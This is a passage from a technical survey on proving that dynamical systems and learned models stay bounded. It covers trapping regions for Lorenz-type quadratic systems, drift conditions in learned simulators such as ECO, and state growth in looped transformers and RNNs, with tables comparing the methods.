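Each entry of A(m) is a constant plus a linear function of m, so the search for m is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints are LMIs. The solver looks for the smallest number a such that A(m) − aI is negative semidefinite for some m. If this minimum is negative, the system is proved to be bounded. If it is zero or positive, no m passes the test. For the Lorenz system, m = (0, 0, 38) makes A(m) diagonal, with entries −10, −1 and −8/3.

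Schlegel and Noack also stated a converse. Suppose the system is bounded and q is "effective", which rules out systems that reduce to purely linear dynamics on some subspace. Then, they wrote, some m must make A(m) at least negative semidefinite. Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2025), in *On Boundedness of Quadratic Dynamics with Energy-Preserving Nonlinearity*, proved this for two dimensions and found a counterexample in three:

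- dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃
- dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3x₃ − x₁x₃
- dx₃/dt = −3x₂ − 3x₃

The test fails here only because squared distance is too simple a function for this system. The middle diagonal entry of A(m) is 0.5 for every m, so the distance from any fixed centre grows far out on the x₂ axis. But the state leaves that axis because the term −3x₂ pushes x₃ away from zero. The products x₂x₃ and −x₁x₃ then rotate x₂ into x₁, which decays. Liao and colleagues give a V of degree four that falls along every trajectory at a rate of at least 0.1V, so every trajectory converges to the origin.

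Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities*, replace the balls with ellipsoids. Their function is V = (x − m)ᵀP(x − m), and the quadratic terms q(x) only have to cancel after weighting by P, so that xᵀPq(x) = 0. One of their examples is a four-variable relative of the Lorenz system with −xz in the second equation and 2xy in the third. The unweighted sum y(−xz) + z(2xy) leaves xyz, but giving y twice the weight of z removes it. Because m and P multiply each other, the problem is no longer convex, so the method alternates between improving m and improving P.

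The three-dimensional counterexample still holds when ellipsoids are allowed, because the weighted condition forces P to be diagonal with equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and the problematic entry stays positive.

### Certified regions and true attractors

Schlegel and Noack also gave a formula for the radius, |d(m)| divided by the slowest damping rate in A(m). For the Lorenz system this is 101.33/1 = 101.33, more than two and a half times the 39.25 found above. The formula is loose because it divides the full length of d(m), which points along z, by the damping rate along y, where damping is weakest. A second semidefinite program finds the smallest ball for a given centre. Heide, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties* that it returns 39.25 for the Lorenz system, the same as the hand calculation.

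The ball's radius of about 39 is nearly the smallest possible for a centre at (0, 0, 38), because the origin is an equilibrium that every trapping region must contain, and it lies 38 away from the centre. The ball is still much larger than the attractor, the set that typical trajectories approach. In simulations x stays between about −20 and 20 and z between about 0 and 48, while the ball extends to 39 in either direction along x and up to 77 along z. The flow also shrinks every volume by a factor of e^13.7, or about 860,000, per unit of time, so the attractor has zero volume and no ball or ellipsoid can fit it closely.

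For the four-variable system, Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify that every trajectory ends up within 50.94 of the origin. The corresponding figure from 1,000 random simulations was 42.34, so the certified bound is at most about 20% too large. For a six-variable model of air flowing over a wing section, their method gave a trapping radius of 430.6, compared with 1,637.56 from the earlier convex method. The ellipsoid in this case is almost a sphere, so its shape explains little of the improvement, most of which they attribute to a limit they placed on the size of m.

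The same programs can shape a model while it is being learned. Heide and colleagues built them into SINDy, a regression method that fits a differential equation to data using a few terms from a library of candidates. Their version alternates between fitting the coefficients and finding a centre m, and discards every model that fails the test. From 5,000 time steps of Lorenz data it recovered σ = 9.990, ρ = 27.968 and β = 2.666, with a trapping radius of 39.31. They note that the models with the lowest prediction error often had the smallest trapping regions, or nearly the smallest, so accuracy did not conflict with a tight bound. The Lorenz test was easy because the library contained exactly the right terms.

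### From differential equations to time steps

These guarantees hold for a differential equation, but a computer advances it in finite steps, and a step can undo the proof. Take dx/dt = −x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x⁴, so every solution goes to zero. Euler's method with step size h replaces the equation by

x(k+1) = x(k) − h x(k)³ = x(k)(1 − h x(k)²).

If x² exceeds 2/h, the factor in brackets is below −1, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. With h = 0.01, the threshold is |x| ≈ 14.1. A trajectory that starts at 15 goes to −18.75, then to about 47 and −1,002, and diverges. A smaller step size raises the threshold but does not remove it.

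The reason is a term that has no counterpart in continuous time. If V is half the squared distance from a centre, an Euler step for dx/dt = f(x) changes it by

h (dV/dt) + ½h²|f(x)|².

For the Lorenz system, dV/dt is quadratic in the state, while |f|² contains fourth powers. At the state (100, 100, 100), V falls by about 126,500 per unit of time, but an Euler step of 0.01 from there raises V from 11,922 to about 18,058.

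The implicit Euler method avoids the problem by evaluating f at the new state instead of the old one. For −x³ this gives x(k+1)(1 + h x(k+1)²) = x(k), so the state shrinks at every step, however large h is. For the Lorenz system, V after a step is at most V before it plus h times dV/dt at the new state, so the ball of radius 39.25 is a trapping region for every step size. However, each step requires solving a system of nonlinear equations.

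Most learned simulators map one snapshot to the next without an underlying differential equation, so the drift condition has to hold for the map itself.

### ECO: a drift condition enforced at every prediction

Tang and colleagues put the drift condition into the model itself. Their simulator, ECO, has two trained parts. One is an ordinary network that proposes the next state. The other is a function V(w) = (w − w_c)ᵀQ(w − w_c), where training sets both the centre w_c and the positive diagonal matrix Q. If w is the present state, the next state must satisfy

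V(next) ≤ α max(V(w), c), with α = 0.99 and a fixed level c.

V must decrease whenever the state is outside the set where V ≤ c, but the state may move freely within that set as long as it does not leave.

If the proposed state meets the condition, ECO keeps it almost unchanged. If its V is too large, ECO uses an explicit formula to replace it with a point on the surface where V equals the limit. A hard switch between the two cases would block the gradients that train V, so ECO blends them with a steep logistic function. The blend can slightly overshoot the limit, but Tang and colleagues bound the overshoot and show that α = 0.99 leaves enough room for it. With their settings, V still falls by at least 0.13% per step outside the set. The proof doesn't depend on what the first network has learned, so nobody has to verify that network afterwards.

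Even an enormous ellipsoid would satisfy the condition, so the training loss includes a penalty on the ellipsoid's volume. On the Lorenz system, the trained ellipsoid fits closely around the attractor, and a run of 40,000 steps from a new starting state reproduced the attractor's shape.

The larger tests used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional example of chaos in space and time, and two-dimensional fluid flow at Reynolds numbers of 40 and 500, where the higher number means stronger turbulence. The baselines were the same networks, a Fourier neural operator (FNO) and a DeepONet, without the projection. Both networks map one spatial field to another. The runs lasted 2,000 steps for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 10,000 for the flow at Reynolds number 40 and 8,000 for the flow at 500.

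The table compares long-run statistics on the grids used in training, using two errors that are zero for a perfect match. The distribution error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of velocity or vorticity. The spectrum error measures the difference in how energy is spread over wavelengths.

| System and network | Distribution error, baseline | Distribution error, ECO | Spectrum error, baseline | Spectrum error, ECO |
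|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, FNO | 5.213 | 0.091 | 29.25 | 0.032 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, DeepONet | 3.355 | 0.030 | 32.86 | 0.132 |
| Flow at 40, FNO | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.617 | 0.479 |
| Flow at 40, DeepONet | 1.066 | 0.003 | 14.93 | 0.813 |
| Flow at 500, FNO | 1.530 | 0.004 | 12.79 | 0.496 |

In the rows with the largest gains, the baseline blew up or drifted far from the attractor, so almost any bounded model would have scored better. Those rows are therefore little help in judging how much the guarantee worsens performance. The row for the FNO at Reynolds number 40 is more informative because the baseline had good statistics by itself. ECO was very slightly worse on one measure and better on the other. On a finer grid than the training grid, the same baseline's distribution error rose to 0.361, while ECO's stayed at 0.046.

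In this one fair comparison, guaranteeing boundedness reduced long-run accuracy by almost nothing. Tang and colleagues report neither the share of runs that diverged nor the error over the first few steps, so a small loss of short-term accuracy remains possible. The projection did take effect in the run at Reynolds number 500, where V reached its limit several times.

### Clipped piecewise-linear networks

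The clipped piecewise-linear networks of Hess and colleagues had a formal guarantee of boundedness in 2023, before ECO, which Tang and colleagues describe as the first learned model of chaotic dynamics with one. The guarantee for the clipped networks holds if the diagonal matrix A has norm below 1. Hess and colleagues describe no training step that enforces this, so a user has to check it after training, which is quick because A is diagonal.

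Hess and colleagues trained 20 models with each method on each data set. The simulated systems were the Lorenz system, Lorenz's 20-variable weather model (Lorenz-96), and a version of that model with several time scales. The real data were a heart recording (ECG) and a brain recording from 64 electrodes (EEG). On the two Lorenz systems and the ECG, each trained model ran freely for 125,000 steps. The researchers discarded the first fifth of each run, because a model can match the data for a while and then converge to an equilibrium.

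The table gives medians for the real recordings. Attractor error measures how far the model's distribution over states is from the true one, and short-term error is the mean squared error 20 steps ahead. During training, gradual forcing moves the model's state part of the way towards the data at each step, while sparse forcing resets it completely to the data at intervals.

| Method | ECG, attractor error | ECG, short-term error | EEG, attractor error | EEG, short-term error |
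|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear network, gradual forcing | 4.3 | 0.0024 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Piecewise-linear network, sparse forcing | 7.1 | 0.005 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Reservoir computer | 5.3 | 0.004 | 14 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 15.2 | 0.025 | 30 | 0.92 |
| SINDy without a boundedness test | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged |

In their table, Hess and colleagues report divergence only for SINDy. They tried several libraries of terms on the two recordings, and every solution quickly diverged. On the simulated Lorenz system, where its library contained the right terms, SINDy matched the piecewise-linear network, with a short-term error of 0.0006 for both. On Lorenz-96, SINDy's short-term error was 0.0046, against 0.12 for the network.

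These results show that a network built to stay bounded can model chaos well. They do not isolate the effect of clipping, because Hess and colleagues did not compare clipped and unclipped versions of the same network.

### Bounded, but on the wrong attractor

A bounded model can still be useless, for example if it always predicts the average state. Less obvious failures of this kind are common. On the EEG data, the network trained with sparse forcing had less than half the short-term error of the one trained with gradual forcing, but its attractor error was almost seven times as large. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the attractor error from 2.1 to 17, although the tanh network is bounded under the same condition on A. The LSTM had the largest error of all. It is also bounded when it runs on its own predictions, as long as its output layer is linear, because h stays between −1 and 1. Many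 of the competing models converged to an equilibrium.

A guarantee can even exclude the right model. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, study a forecaster called DynaBase, which in its simplest form has one parameter, α. It works from a recording of the system. At each step it finds the recorded state s nearest to the present state z, looks up the state s′ that came next in the recording, and predicts

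z(k+1) = s′ + α(z(k) − s).

With α = 0, the model copies the recording. For α between 0 and 1, the distance V from the recording satisfies V(f(x)) ≤ λV(x) + c with λ = α, so every trajectory is bounded. With α above 1, nearby trajectories separate, as they must in a chaotic system, but boundedness is no longer guaranteed.

Hemmer and colleagues fitted a version of DynaBase with a second parameter to 54 chaotic systems in two ways and ran the forecasts for 10,000 steps. Minimising the one-step prediction error gave values of α below 1, so the models were bounded, but they mostly settled into repeating cycles. Minimising the error in the long-run distribution gave a median α of about 1.01. The largest Lyapunov exponents of these models, which measure how fast trajectories separate, had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, against 0.18 for the models fitted to one-step error. Training on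 one-step error does not always fail this way, since ECO was also trained on it and had good long-run statistics. But for DynaBase, requiring α to stay below 1 would have excluded most of the best models.

With α = 1.01 and a recording of just three entries, −1, 1 and −1, DynaBase moves a negative z to 1.01z + 2.01 and a positive z to 1.01z − 2.01. This maps the interval from −2.01 to 2.01 into itself, so every trajectory that starts there is bounded, even though the slope is above 1 everywhere except at the jump. A trajectory that starts at 202, however, moves to 202.01 and grows without limit. The same happens far enough from any recording when α is above 1, because the offset z − s then outgrows the other terms. No global drift condition can hold for such a model, but a proof restricted to a region around the data can still succeed.

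## State growth in trained sequence models and looped transformers

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vectors instead of replacing them. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights. A looped transformer applies the same few layers repeatedly, so a block of 4 layers repeated 8 times has the depth of 32 layers but stores the weights of only 4. A looped transformer is therefore a recurrent system in which each pass through the block is one step. The vectors are its state, and they can grow from pass to pass.

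### Parcae

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass of a looped language model as

h(t+1) = Ā h(t) + B̄ e + R̄(h(t), e).

Here h(t) is the state after t passes, e is the text encoded by a few layers before the loop, and R̄ is everything the sublayers add. The model injects e again at every pass.

The simplest way to inject e is to add it to the state before the block. The block's sublayers then add R̄, giving h + e + R̄. Both Ā and B̄ are therefore the identity matrix, so Ā does not shrink the old state. If R̄ were zero, the state would grow by e at every pass. Other models stack h and e into one vector and multiply it by a trained matrix. Ā is then the part of that matrix that acts on h, and training can push its eigenvalues above 1. An eigenvalue of 1.2 multiplies part of the state by 4.3 over 8 passes and by about 342 over 32.

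Prairie and colleagues' model, Parcae, has a diagonal matrix Ā with entries exp(−Δ_i exp(a_i)). These entries stay between 0 and 1 for any learned values of a_i and the positive step size Δ_i.

Three designs were each trained at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The standard looped model converged only at the lowest rate. A version that also normalises the state inside the block converged at the two lowest, and Parcae converged at all five. In the standard model, the spectral radius of the learned Ā was at least 1 in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged.

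This correlation does not show that Ā caused the failures, but another experiment gives stronger evidence that it did. Prairie and colleagues turned a transformer with 140 million parameters into a looped model, and training diverged. Constraining Ā alone made it converge, with a validation loss of 2.97 at eight passes. Two further changes, varying the number of passes from sequence to sequence and normalising e, reduced the loss at eight passes only slightly, to 2.95, but reduced the loss at a single pass from 8.99 to 3.28.

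Parcae still modelled language well under this constraint. With 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 11.42 on held-out text, against 11.95 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Parcae used more computation than the transformer because it repeats its middle layers. When Prairie and colleagues instead compared models trained with equal computation, looping helped at the largest amounts and was slightly harmful at the smallest.

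### From the constraint to a bound

Prairie and colleagues justify the constraint by dropping R̄ and analysing the remaining linear system. This does not prove that the full state is bounded, because an unbounded R̄ can grow the state faster than the linear part shrinks it, as ReLU can in Salem's network. The argument for a stable linear part plus a bounded part does prove it, but only if R̄ is bounded.

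Normalising the input of every sublayer ensures this, as Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, proves. Layer normalisation takes a token's vector x with d entries, subtracts their mean μ from each entry, and divides by the spread

s = √(|x − μ|²/d + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant. The result has length at most √d, however large x is. A trained scale γ and offset β then raise the limit to at most γ_max √d + |β|, where γ_max is the largest entry of γ in absolute value. RMSNorm, the variant in Parcae, skips the subtraction of the mean and obeys the same limit.

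The rest follows sublayer by sublayer:

- Attention forms weighted averages of normalised vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the averages are bounded.
- The feed-forward network is a continuous function of a normalised vector, so its output is bounded too.
- Later sublayers receive the state plus the earlier outputs, but they also receive it through a normaliser.

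The total R̄ therefore has length at most some constant B, which depends on the weights and not on the state. If a < 1 is the largest entry of Ā, then

|h(t+1)| ≤ a|h(t)| + ‖B̄‖|e| + B,

and the ultimate bound is (‖B̄‖|e| + B)/(1 − a). Suppose a token has 1,024 entries, γ is 1 and β is 0, so that a normalised vector has length at most 32. If the block has four sublayers and none more than doubles the length of its input, B is 256 per token. With a = 0.9, the sublayers contribute at most 2,560 to the bound.

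Even with normalised inputs, the state can grow without limit if Ā is the identity or has an eigenvalue above 1. Normalising the state after every sublayer keeps it bounded for any Ā, much as tanh does in a plain RNN. But the looped models with this normalisation still failed to train at the three highest learning rates, so a bounded state does not guarantee successful training.

The bound also depends on e. An early Parcae run with 1.3 billion parameters looked stable for 150,000 training steps before the state grew very large and the loss spiked. The norm of Ā had stayed steady, and Prairie and colleagues traced the growth to a single layer before the loop that had made e very large. The state jumped on the first pass and then changed little, as the formula would suggest for a large input to a stable loop. Normalising e solved the problem. The proof applies to a network with fixed weights,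 so training can still enlarge the constants in the bound.

### Fixed-point reasoners and looped world models

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) state the missing assumption in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. Their model solves puzzles by looping until its state almost stops changing. Each of its 2L sublayers multiplies the old vector by α₁ and adds β₁ times its own output. Between passes, the model multiplies the state by α₂ and adds β₂ times the input x. The boundedness theorem assumes that α₁ and α₂ are below 1 and that no sublayer output is longer than some constant c, which normalised inputs guarantee.

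Their choice of β₁ and β₂ removes a weakness of the general bound. With q = α₂α₁^(2L), one pass satisfies

|z(t+1)| ≤ q|z(t)| + (1 − q)(|x| + α₂c).

The two weights add up to 1, as in a GRU. The ultimate bound is |x| + α₂c, without the factor 1/(1 − q) that would make it grow without limit as q approaches 1. A model can therefore keep most of its state at each pass without a large bound.

Convergence requires a stronger condition than boundedness. Movahedi and colleagues prove that the state converges if α₂ times the block's Lipschitz constant is below 1, but they say that this is not guaranteed in practice, and for some inputs the state keeps oscillating in a small region. To fix this, they average the new state with the old one. For example, the system x(k+1) = −x(k) alternates forever, but taking the midpoint of the old and new states sends it to zero in one step. If the weight on the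 new state is small enough, averaging gives convergence near any equilibrium where every eigenvalue of the matrix of partial derivatives has a real part below 1.

The model in *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts how an environment responds to actions. It runs an inner loop of passes for each action and an outer loop over successive actions. The paper makes the stronger claim that constraining Ā keeps both loops bounded for rollouts of any length, but its argument is weaker.

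This is correct for the inner loop if the block normalises its sublayer inputs and the injected signal stays fixed. The outer loop needs a separate proof, because the result of one action enters the calculation for the next. Their formula for long rollouts injects the previous state h_k at every inner pass without normalising it. With Ā = 0.5, B̄ = 1 and R̄ = 0, the inner loop converges to 2h_k, so the state almost doubles with every action even though Ā satisfies the constraint. Normalising h_k before injecting it, as their single-step formula does, removes this cause of growth.

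The state can also grow through the matrix C, which multiplies it after the last pass and has no limit on its norm. If C doubles the state and an action takes four passes with Ā = 0.9, the linear part grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.31 per action. Lu and colleagues also penalise large changes of state, but the total change they allow is proportional to the number of actions. They tested five actions in a row in a text-based science environment. The share of exactly correct predictions was 67.2% after the first action and 68.4% after the fifth, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about rollouts of hundreds of steps.

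### Measured stability of looped blocks

A loop can stay bounded without settling. Buehlmaier examined this in small looped transformers with random weights and 16 tokens of 32 entries each. These models resemble Parcae but use layer normalisation and have no separate B̄e term. Most tests set every diagonal entry of Ā to the same value, called the carry.

Buehlmaier ran each loop until it settled and then computed the matrix J of partial derivatives of one pass. The spectral radius of J gives the long-run rate at which small disturbances fade, and the operator norm of J gives the most they can grow in one pass. The table shows both values for one network, and how many of ten random networks had not settled after 20,000 passes.

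| Carry | Spectral radius | Operator norm | Networks not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.928 | 1.735 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.901 | 1.481 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.968 | 1.302 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 1.041 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.986 | 1.018 | 2 of 10 |

In every network that settled, at every carry in the table, the spectral radius was below 1 but the operator norm was above 1, so none of these loops is a contraction in ordinary length. When the entries of Ā differed, the norm was just below 1 in two cases (0.992 and 0.997). In both, at least one entry of Ā was 0.99, which left the spectral radius at about 0.99.

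The normalisers make the operator norm fall towards 1 as the carry rises. At a settled state, the new contribution R̄ replaces what the carry removes, so the state's length is |R̄|/(1 − carry). In the network above, the length is about 33 for a carry of 0.3 and 544 for 0.95. A normaliser divides by the spread of its input, so the same disturbance has less effect on a larger state.

Pervez and Locatello's point that errors can grow before they die out also applies here. Buehlmaier gives the example of the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), whose eigenvalues are both 0.9. A disturbance of length 1 along the second coordinate grows at first because each step adds five times the second coordinate to the first. Its length peaks at 19.4 after nine or ten steps and does not fall below 1 until step 55. In a model that stops after eight passes, the disturbance would therefore only grow.

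The discrete Lyapunov equation gives a quadratic V that falls at every step for such a matrix, and therefore also near a settled state of the real loop. This V proves nothing about states further away. The running example, for instance, has two stable equilibria but is unstable at the origin. Measuring J along a whole trajectory is not enough to prove stability there either, because the growth of a disturbance depends on the product of the matrices. The matrices with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have spectral radius 0, yet applying them alternately multiplies one direction by 4 every two steps. No measurement of J is needed to show that the networks that never settled are bounded, because R̄ is bounded and the carry is below 1.

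A trained model's settled state may have little to do with its task. Buehlmaier trained a looped model to copy a symbol across a gap, with attention restricted so that information could move only one position per pass. The loop was stable and bounded, but the answer was available only before the state settled. Accuracy was 100% at pass 8, where the model gave its answer, but fell to 42% at pass 10 and to chance by pass 12. The spectral radius at pass 8 was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for another. At the settled state it was about 0.72, down from 0.84 before training.

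Larger networks may be less likely to settle. At a carry of 0.9, as the number of entries per token rose from 32 to 256, the average gap between the spectral radius and 1 fell from 0.021 to 0.006, and the share of networks that did not settle rose from 17% to 29%. These networks had random weights and are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for trained language models.

### What stability constraints cost

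The best-known comparison of stable and unconstrained recurrent networks, Miller and Hardt's *Stable Recurrent Models* (2019), predates looped language models. Miller and Hardt trained plain RNNs and LSTMs both without constraints and under conditions that force contraction. For the RNN, they capped the singular values of W below 1 after every training step. For the LSTM, they rescaled the weight matrices to meet row-sum limits that guarantee contraction over a certain number of time steps.

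| Task and measure | RNN, free | RNN, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, prediction error | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely hurt the RNN's performance, but it raised the LSTM's word perplexity by 18%, and the unconstrained LSTM was the best language model in the comparison. Part of the gap may come from the training settings, which Miller and Hardt tuned for the unconstrained models and reused for the constrained ones.

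They also argue that requiring stability hurts performance less than the gap suggests. Using inputs from the data, they searched for pairs of states that the unconstrained LSTMs would drive apart. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, though the search could have missed worse ones. This result suggests that a weaker stability condition might have hurt performance less, but they did not train an LSTM under one.

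More recent designs impose weaker constraints. Parcae constrains only the linear part of the loop, leaving the block free to separate nearby states, and the models that satisfied this constraint trained more reliably and predicted text better. Movahedi and colleagues bound the state and reach 94.2% on a set of very hard sudokus with 7 million parameters, against a reported 74.7% for an earlier looped model of the same size, though the two models also differ in other ways. In a closer comparison, they tested two bounded versions of their own model, one bounded by scaling and the other by normalising the state after every sublayer. The scaled version kept improving for almost twice as much computation, so the method of bounding can affect performance.

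Buehlmaier's copying task directly tests whether a model needs a large carry. When every training example used eight passes, models with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0 all learned to copy perfectly across the longest gap. When the number of passes varied between 7 and 16, models with a carry of 0.5 still learned, though less reliably, but those with 0.02 or 0 stayed at chance. In this task, keeping the carry below 1 did no harm unless it was very small and the number of passes varied.

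### What a bound or contraction rules out

Contraction rules out permanent memory. If two trajectories receive the same inputs from some point on, a contraction factor of 0.9 shrinks their difference to 1% within 44 steps. Miller and Hardt use this to show that a contracting network is almost equivalent to one that uses only a fixed window of recent inputs. For example, if the factor is 0.9 and each input can shift the state by at most 1, starting from zero and processing only the last 66 inputs gives a state within 0.01 of the one obtained from the full sequence.

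No such network can store one bit indefinitely at a fixed precision. Nor can it compute whether an arbitrarily long sequence contains an odd number of ones, because changing the first symbol changes the answer no matter how many symbols follow. Boundedness does not rule out either task. The running example stays bounded and keeps the sign of its starting state forever.

The size of the bound matters for counting. If an LSTM cell's forget and input gates are almost 1, and its tanh term is near 1 for each letter a and near −1 for each letter b, then the cell state c rises by about 1 per a and falls by about 1 per b. It therefore returns close to zero when a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found in 2018 that LSTMs can count by growing a cell state this way, while GRUs cannot.

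The LSTM is still bounded, so its count drifts. With gate pre-activations of 10, the cell state c ends at about −0.5 after 100 a's and 100 b's, but at about −43 after 1,000 of each. Larger pre-activations reduce the drift and raise the bound. Once the gates round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the cell can count exactly up to 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored number.

A tight bound removes this ability to count. If training keeps the forget gate below 0.9, c can never exceed 10. With the gate at 0.9 and the other factors near 1, c is 9.95 after 50 a's and 9.9997 after 100, too close to tell the two counts apart reliably. A GRU has a similar problem because each coordinate ends up between −1 and 1. If one coordinate has to represent every count from 0 to 1,000, at least two counts lie within 0.002 of each other.

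A bounded network can still count up to a fixed limit if it has enough neurons. Twenty units with two stable states each can represent 2^20, or about a million, counts in binary, and all of these states stay within a small bound. Such a network is not contracting. A bound does rule out counting without limit when the number of units and the precision are both fixed.

In a looped transformer, contraction would apply from one pass to the next, not along the text. The final state would not depend on the starting state, but early words would still influence it because the model injects e at every pass and attention can reach all earlier tokens. Movahedi and colleagues tested whether their model could track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects, where the first permutation matters as much as the last. After training on sequences of 32 permutations, it was about 98%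 accurate on sequences of 128. A recurrent network that contracts along the sequence could not stay this accurate at a fixed precision as the sequences grew longer.
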